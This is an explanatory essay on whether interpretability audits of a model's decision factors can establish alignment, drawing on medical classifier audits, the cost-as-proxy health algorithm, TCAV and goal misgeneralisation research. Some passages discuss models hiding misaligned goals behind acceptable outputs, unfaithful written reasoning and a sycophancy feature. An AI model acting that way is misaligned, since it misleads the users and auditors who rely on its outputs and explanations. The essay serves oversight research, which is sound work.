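# Checking a model's decision factors against human values: the case for interpretability and its limits

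## What it means to check a model's decision factors

Interpretability research studies how a trained machine-learning model gets from its input to its output. Some researchers in the field have proposed using it to check models against human values. They would find out what factors a model's decisions depend on, describe those factors in words people understand, and ask whether people would accept them as reasons. A decision factor is anything about the input or the situation that, if changed, would change the model's output.

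A dermatologist who runs a photograph of a mole through a diagnostic program and gets the answer "malignant" may well want to know what in the picture the answer depended on before she acts on it. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues investigated this for five dermatology classifiers, two of them consumer smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (May 2023). For each classifier, they trained a second model to redraw photographs of skin so that the classifier would score them as more benign or more malignant. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of the redrawn pictures in pairs, without knowing which was which, and noted the differences they saw.

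Many of the differences they noted would reassure a colleague. In most pairs, the lesion was darker in one picture than in the other, and some classifiers' outputs also depended on a blue-white veil over the lesion, which dermatologists treat as a specific sign of melanoma. Other differences were debatable, such as brown spots on the surrounding skin. These can reflect age or past sun exposure, and sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma, but no established diagnostic guideline lists them. Lighting and colour balance also affected many classifiers' outputs, and DeGrave and colleagues judged that dependence almost certainly undesirable. To confirm the dependence, they digitally shifted the colour of 20,260 images. One classifier, DeepDerm, scored pinker pictures as more benign, while another, an app named Scanoma, scored them as more malignant.

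A model can give a correct answer for a bad reason. Scanoma may score a melanoma as malignant partly because the lamp in the consulting room gave the photograph a pink cast. Accuracy statistics will count that answer as right, though the same mole might fall below the threshold under a different lamp. Scanoma also gave a wrong answer for a good reason when it scored one benign lesion as malignant because of its dark, atypical pigmentation. The dermatologists on the team said they would have taken a biopsy as well.

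A legitimate factor is one that the relevant people, profession or law accept as a reason for a decision. A spurious factor predicts the training labels but is not a reason for the decision. Models learn spurious factors because training rewards whatever predicts the labels. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior co-author of the dermatology audit, guesses that a model may have learned to use hair because one training set happened to contain many confirmed melanomas on hairy skin. But the audit found that hair pushed scores in different directions depending on the type of image.

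A model that relies on a spurious factor can fail when conditions change. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined systems that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with apparent accuracy but failed in new hospitals because their outputs depended on confounding factors rather than the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had already studied whether such systems carry over from one hospital to another, using 158,323 radiographs from three institutions. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also warned that testing on outside data does not always reveal this problem, since a model can pass such a test without relying on medically relevant signs.

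Newer models have the same weakness. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) edited normal chest X-rays to add a single disease and compared models' predictions before and after. Predictions for other diseases also changed in every model they tested. Even in Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of the change may come from the editing tool, which also enlarged the heart in 35 to 50 per cent of images for most prompts that named a different condition. But retraining the models on the edited images reduced the effect, which suggests that much of it came from the models.

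### Values and knowledge

Been Kim, then a researcher at Google Brain, gave an early statement of the programme on one slide of her 2018 conference talk, *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*. She told her audience that responsible use of machine learning requires that "our values are aligned" and "our knowledge is reflected". The paper behind the talk, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), also lists making sure that models reflect people's values among the purposes of interpretability.

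The two aims are easy to confuse. A model reflects knowledge to the extent that its decision factors match what experts know about the subject. Kim's example was a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. She compared the signs that affected its output with the signs that eye doctors use. Whether a model fits people's values depends on whether they would permit it to use a factor at all. One of her examples of this was a classifier that labels pictures of people as doctors, where the question was whether gender affected the label.

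Gender might predict the label "doctor" quite well if most of the doctors in the training pictures are men. Testing the model's accuracy on similar pictures would then not reveal that it relies on gender, and knowing more about medicine would not help. A factor that the law forbids is unacceptable even if it predicts well. But when a model's factors conflict with expert knowledge, the expert may be wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that where a network outperforms people, its factors could help people improve.

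Kim explained the knowledge aim more fully in a 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. A doctor examining a cell specimen for cancer might look for fused glands and consider the patient's age and any history of chemotherapy. If researchers can show that a model's output depends on the same factors, the doctor has some grounds for using the model. It would be a problem if the output depended on a bluish colour artefact in the images.

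She said people need to understand a model "just enough to safely use the tool", just as someone can use a chainsaw by following the manual's warnings without knowing how the engine works. She also rejected the suggestion that the purpose of interpretability was to build trust. She said it is easy to get people to trust something, and that interpretability should help people see when a system is not safe to use.

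### Terms for looking inside a model

Some checks, such as the colour-shift test on the skin classifiers, need only black-box access, meaning access to a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access extends to the model's internals, chiefly its activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Kim said in the interview that people think in concepts, which are properties they can name and recognise, such as "striped" or "female", rather than in such numbers. She was answering a view she attributed to Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, that networks are already very interpretable because anyone can look up every one of those numbers. A concept audit checks which concepts a model's decisions depend on, and a person then judges whether the decisions should depend on them.

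A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model's later computations may not use it. Naseem (2026) repeats this caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey of the field.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and people try to label it by looking at the inputs that activate it.

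Ablation means removing a feature or direction from the activations to see how the output changes. If the output changes, it depended in some way on what the researchers removed, a dependence that a probe alone cannot show.

A faithful explanation describes the computation that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, which matters most for language models because they can write out their reasoning in fluent prose. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses interpretability tools to compare this written reasoning with models' internal computation, and reports a consistently poor match across three tasks and three model families. Further training improved the match considerably, but on some tasks it did so by changing how the model reasoned, and on others by changing what it reported.

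### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the case for treating a concept audit as a check on alignment runs as follows.

1. Researchers can measure which factors a model's decisions depend on.
2. They can express those factors in concepts that people recognise.
3. People can judge which of the factors are legitimate.
4. Developers can remove the illegitimate factors, or stop the output from depending on them.
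5. A model left with only legitimate factors is aligned with what people want from it.

Even the measurement in step 1 can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Mask of Truth*, which covers experiments on masking parts of medical images, warns, based on photographs of the eye, that a model's output can depend on the correct region of an image but the wrong feature within it. Similarly, the dermatology audit's redrawn images often had darker skin around the lesion, and DeGrave and colleagues could not separate the effect of a patient's skin tone from that of dim lighting. An effect from either would be worrying, but each would need a different fix.

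Step 2 translates a network's numbers into human concepts, and Kim and colleagues say this translation will be incomplete. They describe the numbers and the concepts as two different spaces, and an interpretation as a map from one to the other that need not cover everything in either. Some concepts are also hard to express in the model's medium. Kim's example was "love", for a model that takes only images. TCAV, her method for scoring how much a chosen concept affects a model's output, can test only concepts that somebody has already thought of. DeGrave and colleagues let their dermatologists write down any difference they could describe, but acknowledged that the dermatologists might still have missed patterns peculiar to AI.

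Lighting is an easy factor to judge, but brown spots are harder. People disagree more widely on moral questions. Naseem notes that human values differ and often conflict across individuals and cultures, so whether a factor counts as "legitimate" depends partly on who is judging.

The retinopathy work gives an early example of why someone might want to remove a factor. For the mildest grade of the disease, the model's output depended on a type of aneurysm that points to a more severe grade, and the model often overstated the severity of mild cases. The eye doctor who advised Kim and colleagues said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. But removing a factor can introduce new errors. When Cooke and colleagues retrained a chest X-ray model on edited images, it lost most of its shortcuts but tended to underpredict one disease whenever another was present, because each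 edited image had only one disease added.

### The argument for language models

These examples come from image classifiers, but researchers make the same argument about language models. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that building aligned systems requires understanding their internals. They say that training on human feedback improves a language model's outputs without verifying the process that produces them, so a model could give acceptable answers while pursuing a misaligned goal. They want developers to design models for inspection from the start, with separable parts and permanent records of internal states.

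Sengupta and colleagues propose most of the five steps. Auditors would measure what an output depends on by copying activations from one run of the model into another and seeing which components restore the correct answer. A regulator could then check whether the model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms. If they do not, developers could edit or ablate the responsible components and leave the rest of the model working. Sengupta and colleagues also expect certifiers, insurers and corporate buyers to use the same evidence.

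This position paper reports no such audit and lists many obstacles to one. The techniques take a lot of computation and expert labour and do not yet scale to the largest models. More than one explanation may fit the same behaviour, and internal features often map only indirectly onto human categories. Sengupta and colleagues also warn of "explanation theater", a compelling account of a model that fails under scrutiny. In an audit, this would be worse than no explanation because it could give a regulator false confidence. They propose pilot audits on medium-sized open models as a first step.

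Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that for high-stakes decisions many people will prefer, and some will insist on, an AI system that reasons as they would and reports its reasoning faithfully. They surveyed 150 Americans, who were asked to assume that all the systems on offer were equally accurate. A majority preferred human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 domains, including bail decisions and military targeting. The survey measured preferences and does not show that such systems would be safer.

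Keswani and colleagues distinguish two failures. An explanation may be impossible to verify, or it may be verifiable but reveal reasoning unlike a person's. As an example of the second, several models of human choice assume that people add up weighted considerations, but many interviewees described rules with thresholds. A model that adds up weighted considerations could use exactly the factors a person cares about and still combine them in a way the person would not recognise.

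### From legitimate factors to an aligned model

The way a model combines its factors is one reason why step 5 is the most disputed of the five. The output of ModelDerm, another of the skin classifiers, depended on how dark a lesion was, as a dermatologist's opinion would. But on magnified images, which were absent from its training data, darker pigmentation pushed its score towards benign, the opposite of the effect it should have had. An audit can catch this by recording the direction of each effect, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

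A mistaken objective is harder to catch. A model's objective can mean either what its decisions promote or what its training rewarded, and neither is a list of factors. Developers also usually train on a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. Suppose two melanoma classifiers rely on the same medically reasonable signs, but training penalised one most heavily for missed cancers and the other for unnecessary biopsies. An auditor who had only the two lists of factors would pass both, even though the classifiers would recommend biopsies for different patients.

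Kim's slide does not commit her to step 5, because she lists conditions that responsible use requires without claiming that they are enough. Sengupta and colleagues do not endorse step 5 either, and conclude that alignment needs interpretability together with methods that shape behaviour. But anyone who takes a clean concept audit as proof that a model is aligned is assuming step 5.

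## Theory: why acceptable factors do not guarantee the right objective

Step 5, the inference from legitimate factors to an aligned model, can fail in three ways. Developers may train a model on the wrong target, even if every input it uses is acceptable. A model may use the right factors but give them the wrong weights. And a model's objective may match the intended one in every tested case but differ elsewhere. These failures can occur together, since a wrong target usually leads to wrong weights, but each needs a different check.

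### A wrong target

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

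The algorithm's inputs came from a year of insurance claims. They covered each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The algorithm was trained to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year, and the hospital treated this prediction as a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients above the 55th percentile.

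Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their health in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Counting diagnoses may understate illness in people who see doctors less often, but measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

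In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The algorithm nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared predictions with actual costs would have found little bias. The disparity arose because cost differs from need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and child care, as well as discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. An accurate prediction of cost will therefore understate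 Black patients' needs, even if the model never receives race as an input.

Doctors would probably accept most of the inputs as signs of need. Past costs are more questionable, but removing them might have changed little, because diagnoses, procedures and medications also predict future costs. The researchers changed the target instead. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

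| Training target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well at finding both expensive and sick patients, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. Doctors' own decisions corrected little of the difference. Black patients were 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled in the real programme, but would have been 29.2 per cent if the hospital had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health.

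The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The same inputs had produced both a badly biased model and a much less biased one, which is direct evidence against step 5.

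Cost was a plausible target because the programme existed partly to save money, and an actuarial society's evaluation of ten widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, which discusses the case, argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure of how much care people use.

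Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem without looking inside the model, because they knew its training target and had health records to compare it with. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, suggest looking for such problems before training by drawing a diagram of what causes what. Someone planning to predict need from cost would have to ask how access to care affects cost, and how ethnicity affects access. The data alone cannot settle which diagram is right, so this check also depends on expert knowledge.

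### The right factors with the wrong weights

In this invented example, two models rank patients for a similar programme. Each model uses only two factors, the patient's number of chronic conditions and last year's spending in thousands of dollars. Doctors accept both factors as signs of need.

- Model N: score = 2 × conditions + 0.1 × spending
- Model C: score = 0.5 × conditions + 1 × spending

| Patient | Conditions | Spending (thousands) | Score from N | Score from C |
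|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 8.8 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 12.3 | 6 |

If the programme has one place left, Model N gives it to patient B and Model C gives it to patient A. An audit that records only the direction of each effect cannot distinguish the models, because both factors raise the score in both. Kim's TCAV score has this limitation, since it measures how often a concept raises the output but not by how much.

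One reply is that the auditor should also measure the size of each effect. One extra condition raises the score by the same amount as $20,000 of extra spending in Model N, and $500 in Model C. This exchange rate matters more than the raw weights, because doubling both weights in a model would not change how it ranks patients.

This separates the models, but the auditor still cannot tell from it which one is right. Patient B has two more conditions than patient A, and patient A has $5,000 more spending, so a model of this form puts B first exactly when one condition counts for more than $2,500 of spending. To say whether B should come first, the auditor has to know whether a condition should count for more than that, which does not follow from agreeing that both factors are legitimate.

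The auditor could partly determine the right exchange rate by showing doctors pairs of patients and asking who needs the place more. If they choose B over A, the rate must be above $2,500, which rules out Model C. Each further pair can narrow the range. But this test relies mostly on people's judgements about outcomes, so the auditor learns a good part of the objective by asking people for it.

Neural networks make the exchange rate between factors harder to measure, because the effect of a factor can change from one input to another. In an extreme case, the score of the skin classifier ModelDerm responded to dark pigment in the opposite direction on magnified images. A weighted sum has the same exchange rate for every patient, but a network's may differ between patients. An auditor who measured it on typical patients could miss a bad rate among patients with rare combinations of illnesses.

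### Objectives that agree until conditions change

A model can learn the wrong objective even when its training target is correct. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

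One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

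Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In their terms, the intended objective, *R*, is the reward used in training, and the behavioural objective, *R′*, is the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to maximise. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same actions, so the reward did not favour one over the other. The same ambiguity arises in classifiers when two signals predict the labels equally well.

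An agent might also score badly because it has lost its skills, so the researchers needed to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. Their definition compares how probable the agent's path, *τ*, is under two explanations. The first is that the agent was pursuing some reward, and *p*agent(*τ*) is the path's probability averaged over all the rewards under consideration, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. The second is that the agent was following a fixed rule with no goal behind it, and *p*device(*τ*) is the corresponding average over such rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward but *p*agent(*τ*) is on average greater than *p*device(*τ*).

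Langosco and colleagues computed both quantities in a small grid world. Their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a program was goal-directed when it reliably walked to where its goal used to be, and 0.07 for a program that got stuck when its starting point moved. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide in advance how plausible each objective is.

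In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" also led to the same actions during training. To separate them, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The network also has a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An auditor who took these estimates to be the agent's objective would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall, although its behavior fit "go right" instead.

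Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could find coins placed anywhere. The fix was easy because the researchers already knew which two goals to separate.

Success rates can also make the problem look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with the coin in new places, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent in the same work kept learning in the new levels without receiving any reward there, and turned back for coins in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck.

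A concept audit could probably have caught the original CoinRun failure by showing that the coin had little or no effect on the agent's decisions. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, report evidence that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes, because an agent that does not represent the coin has no internal signal that the coin has moved.

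An audit of factors would have more difficulty with another experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The agent moved through a maze with keys and chests, and it received a reward only for opening a chest, which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, though half of the keys were useless.

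Keys and chests were both legitimate factors for the agent to consider when training in that game. An auditor who listed the factors behind its decisions would have found none to remove. The agent's mistake was to value keys for their own sake, which barely hurt its performance in the training mazes.

### Why behaviour does not identify a reward

An auditor may be unable to identify a model's objective from its behaviour alone. Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions would make a given pattern of behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero for everything, since every action is then equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.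 They offer a way round it for agents whose choices include a particular kind of randomness.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the best action. Other ambiguity disappears with observation in more environments, because two rewards with the same best action in one environment may have different best actions in another. Moving the coin in CoinRun created such an environment.

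Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that arises when an observer does not know how rational an agent is, and that more observation does not remove. They model the agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p* that turns the reward into a policy *π*, a rule for what to do in each situation. The observer sees only the policy and has to find a planner and reward for which *p*(*R*) = *π*.

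Any reward function is compatible with an observed policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway. Suppose a program always gives the last place in a care programme to the sicker of two patients. Its choices fit the natural explanation that it aims to help the sickest and chooses well. They fit equally well with the aim of helping the healthiest, if its planner always picks the worst option by that standard.

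The second reading seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual method of preferring simpler explanations does not rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The second reading differs from the sensible one only by a change of sign in the reward and another in the planner, so the two are about equally simple. Other readings are even simpler, such as one that gives the agent a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. This reproduces the behaviour but gives no information about what the agent wants.

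Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language in which the sensible reading is the shortest, and they claim their result only for "reasonable" languages. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about how rational the agent is or what it is likely to want, because observation alone cannot supply them. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them.

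Their result therefore rules out a proof from behaviour alone, but not reasonable inference. It also concerns an observer who sees only behaviour, whereas an auditor of an AI model may know how developers trained it and may be able to examine its activations. That information could rule out many of the absurd readings, provided the auditor can tell which internal states play the role of a goal.

### Representing something and wanting it

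Current interpretability tools are better at finding what a model represents than at finding what it aims for. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes a concept, such as "human", from a proposition, which combines concepts into something that can be true or false. He also distinguishes a proposition from an attitude towards it, such as believing it or having it as a goal.

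If an auditor finds that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the auditor knows the whole proposition, they still need to know whether the model believes it or has it as a goal. In one of Chalmers's examples, the proposition is that members of a demographic group are often denied loans. A lender could use the belief to correct for past discrimination, while the goal would continue it.

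These terms do not require an AI system to have a mind. Chalmers points out that a thermostat can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and aim for 70, and that goals in this modest sense help people predict what a system will do.

He describes two kinds of evidence about what an internal state represents. One is the information the state carries, and the other is what the rest of the system uses it for. Probes rely mainly on the first kind. In one experiment he discusses, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activations for a square from black to white, the network made moves better suited to the altered board.

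The combination is good evidence that the network kept track of the board and used this information to choose moves. It does not show whether the network was trying to win. Probes are also hard to extend from beliefs to goals, because training a probe requires known answers. The researchers could see where the tiles were on the board, but they had no independent record of the network's goals.

Sparse autoencoders do not require researchers to choose every concept in advance, but it is not obvious that their features include goals. Chalmers discusses a sycophancy feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It is active when the model flatters people. This could mean that the model has the goal of being sycophantic, but a model can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy. He allows that some features may encode goals.

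Chalmers would like a "thought log", a running record of a system's beliefs and goals. For a chess program, an entry might record the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. No existing method can produce such a log reliably. A language model's written reasoning comes closest in form because it can state goals in ordinary sentences, but it is often unfaithful and likely to leave things out.

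Chalmers also proposes that, roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. This assumes that the system acts sensibly on its beliefs, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that behaviour alone cannot justify this kind of assumption. Chalmers treats this assumption as part of what it means to believe or want something. If he is right, the interpretation that a program always fails at its true aim is not a serious alternative.

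On that view, reading a model's beliefs can help an auditor narrow down the model's goals. If a CoinRun agent has no representation of the coin, it cannot be pursuing the coin. But finding such a representation does not show that the agent is pursuing the coin, because it could represent the coin accurately and still run past it.

### Reading and changing the objective directly

If the objective were a separate part of the model that people could read, the auditor would not need to infer it from decision factors. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, alignment researcher John Wentworth went further and argued that developers could then replace the objective. He calls this proposal "Just Retarget the Search".

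The proposal assumes that a capable model will have internal concepts that match the ones people care about, and that it will contain a general search process that looks for ways to reach whatever goal it is given. With good enough interpretability tools, developers would then do the following.

1. Find the internal concept for the target they want, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the search process.
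3. Connect the search process directly to that concept, so that it becomes the goal.

If this worked, it would remove the problem in CoinRun, where a model learns a different objective from the one its designers rewarded. It would also avoid the difficulty Chalmers describes, because a concept connected to the search process in this way would function as a goal. But developers would still have to choose the right target, and they could repeat the mistake of the health-care algorithm by pointing the search at next year's medical costs. Wentworth acknowledges this and does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

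Commenters on the post mainly doubted that models contain a search process of this kind. One argued that a model lacks the compute to compare huge numbers of plans, so it will compare only a few, and most of its computation will go into generating them. Changing the goal used to compare plans would then leave much of its behaviour unchanged. Another gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with many shortcuts for judging whether a position is winning. With the goal of keeping as many pawns as possible instead, it could still search, but those shortcuts would be useless.

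Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. He also pointed out that people can figure out how to do very different tasks at work. The first commenter eventually accepted that a model could have a structure that allows retargeting, but still expected real systems to rely more on habits specific to their training. Settling this disagreement will probably require studying how trained networks work.

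The assumption about concepts is also open to doubt. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that any concepts a model has of what people care about could be very fuzzy. If developers connected a search process to a fuzzy version of "what the user intends", it might work well in ordinary cases and badly in unusual ones, which would recreate the CoinRun problem.

Turner and colleagues tested part of the idea in 2023 on a small network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. They found channels that tracked where the cheese was, and they could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activations in those channels. This is what one would expect if the channels helped to set the mouse's destination.

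But they did not find one overall goal they could replace. They could only partly control the network, which pursued different goals in different contexts. This fits what Langosco and colleagues had found with similar mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, their agent learned to go to the corner. As they spread the cheese over a larger area, the agent got better at finding it elsewhere, but the cheese's location still influenced the agent until the area was quite large.

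The maze experiment therefore supports a limited version of the reply to step 5's critics. At least one trained network had internal states that helped determine its destination, and researchers could find and edit them. The experiment does not establish that the network had a general search process, or that larger models keep their objectives in a form people can read. The researchers also knew from the start that cheese was a likely goal, and they could check each edit by watching where the mouse went. An auditor of a language model would have far more candidate goals to test, and many of them would not visibly change an ordinary conversation.

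## How a concept test works, and what its first trials found

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument need a way to connect a network's activations to concepts. Kim and colleagues presented one, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. The auditor defines a concept by choosing example pictures, so the concept need not be one of the network's training labels. The method works on a trained network without retraining it.

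### From example pictures to a score

To test whether stripes affect a network's "zebra" output, an auditor would do the following.

1. Collect pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This is the concept activation vector.
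5. For each zebra picture, calculate whether a tiny step along this vector would raise the network's zebra score.
6. Report the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would.

The calculation for each picture is a directional derivative, the rate at which a function changes in a given direction. Let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations for picture *x*, and let *h* be the function that the rest of the network computes from those activations to the zebra score. Let *v* be the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is then

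*S*(*x*) = lim(ε→0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here ∇*h* is the gradient, a list of how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of *v* and adding up the results gives *S*(*x*). If *X* is the set of all the zebra pictures, the TCAV score is

TCAV = (number of pictures in *X* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of pictures in *X*)

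A score near 1 means a step towards "striped" raises the zebra output for almost every zebra picture. A score near 0 means the step raises it for almost none, and a score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

The table shows an invented example with a layer of two activations and a class of five zebra pictures. It gives the sensitivities for two concept vectors, which an auditor might get by training the linear classifier twice with different random pictures. The gradient differs between pictures because the rest of the network is not linear.

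| Picture | Gradient | *S* with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) | *S* with *v* = (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | (−1, −0.5) | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| E | (0.5, 2) | 1.9 | 1.6 |

For picture A and the first vector, the sum is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. With the second vector, the score drops to 0.6, although only picture C's sensitivity changed sign, and it was close to zero both times.

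The linear classifier is a probe. Kim and colleagues found that such probes detected colours accurately at every layer of a network, and detected objects and people more accurately in later layers. The derivative is meant to show whether the network also uses the concept.

### Testing for chance results

The procedure produces a vector even if the "concept" pictures are a random handful. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random comparison pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold because they test more than one hypothesis. If the average does not differ significantly, they discard the concept for that layer. In one layer, for example, the test removed the concept "dotted", which had a high score for zebras.

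The code they released works slightly differently. It compares the concept's scores with scores from random vectors, not with a fixed 0.5, according to *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021). The number of runs also varies widely in practice, and the usage example on Kim and colleagues' code page sets only two.

A score from only a few runs can mislead. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) points out that a practitioner may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. It shows that using more random pictures makes the vector more stable but often not the score, because the sensitivity of pictures like C in the table can still flip from positive to negative. It recommends averaging over several runs. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends using all the pictures for a single vector and counting a sensitivity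 near zero as about half a vote.

A concept can pass the significance test and still matter very little. Suppose the scores from 500 runs average 0.52 and have a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and counts as significant. All the runs also use the same concept pictures, so if every picture of "striped" happened to show fabric, the scores could be consistent across runs even though the direction partly means "fabric".

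To look for this kind of problem, Kim and colleagues ranked other pictures by how well their activations lined up with a concept vector. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. The vector evidently carried some information about clothing, perhaps because the pictures of CEOs included suits and ties. Kim and colleagues suggest using such rankings to find biases in the example pictures.

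### Gender and race in two standard networks

Kim and colleagues tried the method on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. Many results were unsurprising. Red mattered for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". They also found that arms mattered for "dumbbell", using just 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine. Arms often appear in pictures of dumbbells but are not part of a dumbbell, so they are a fairly clear case of a spurious factor.

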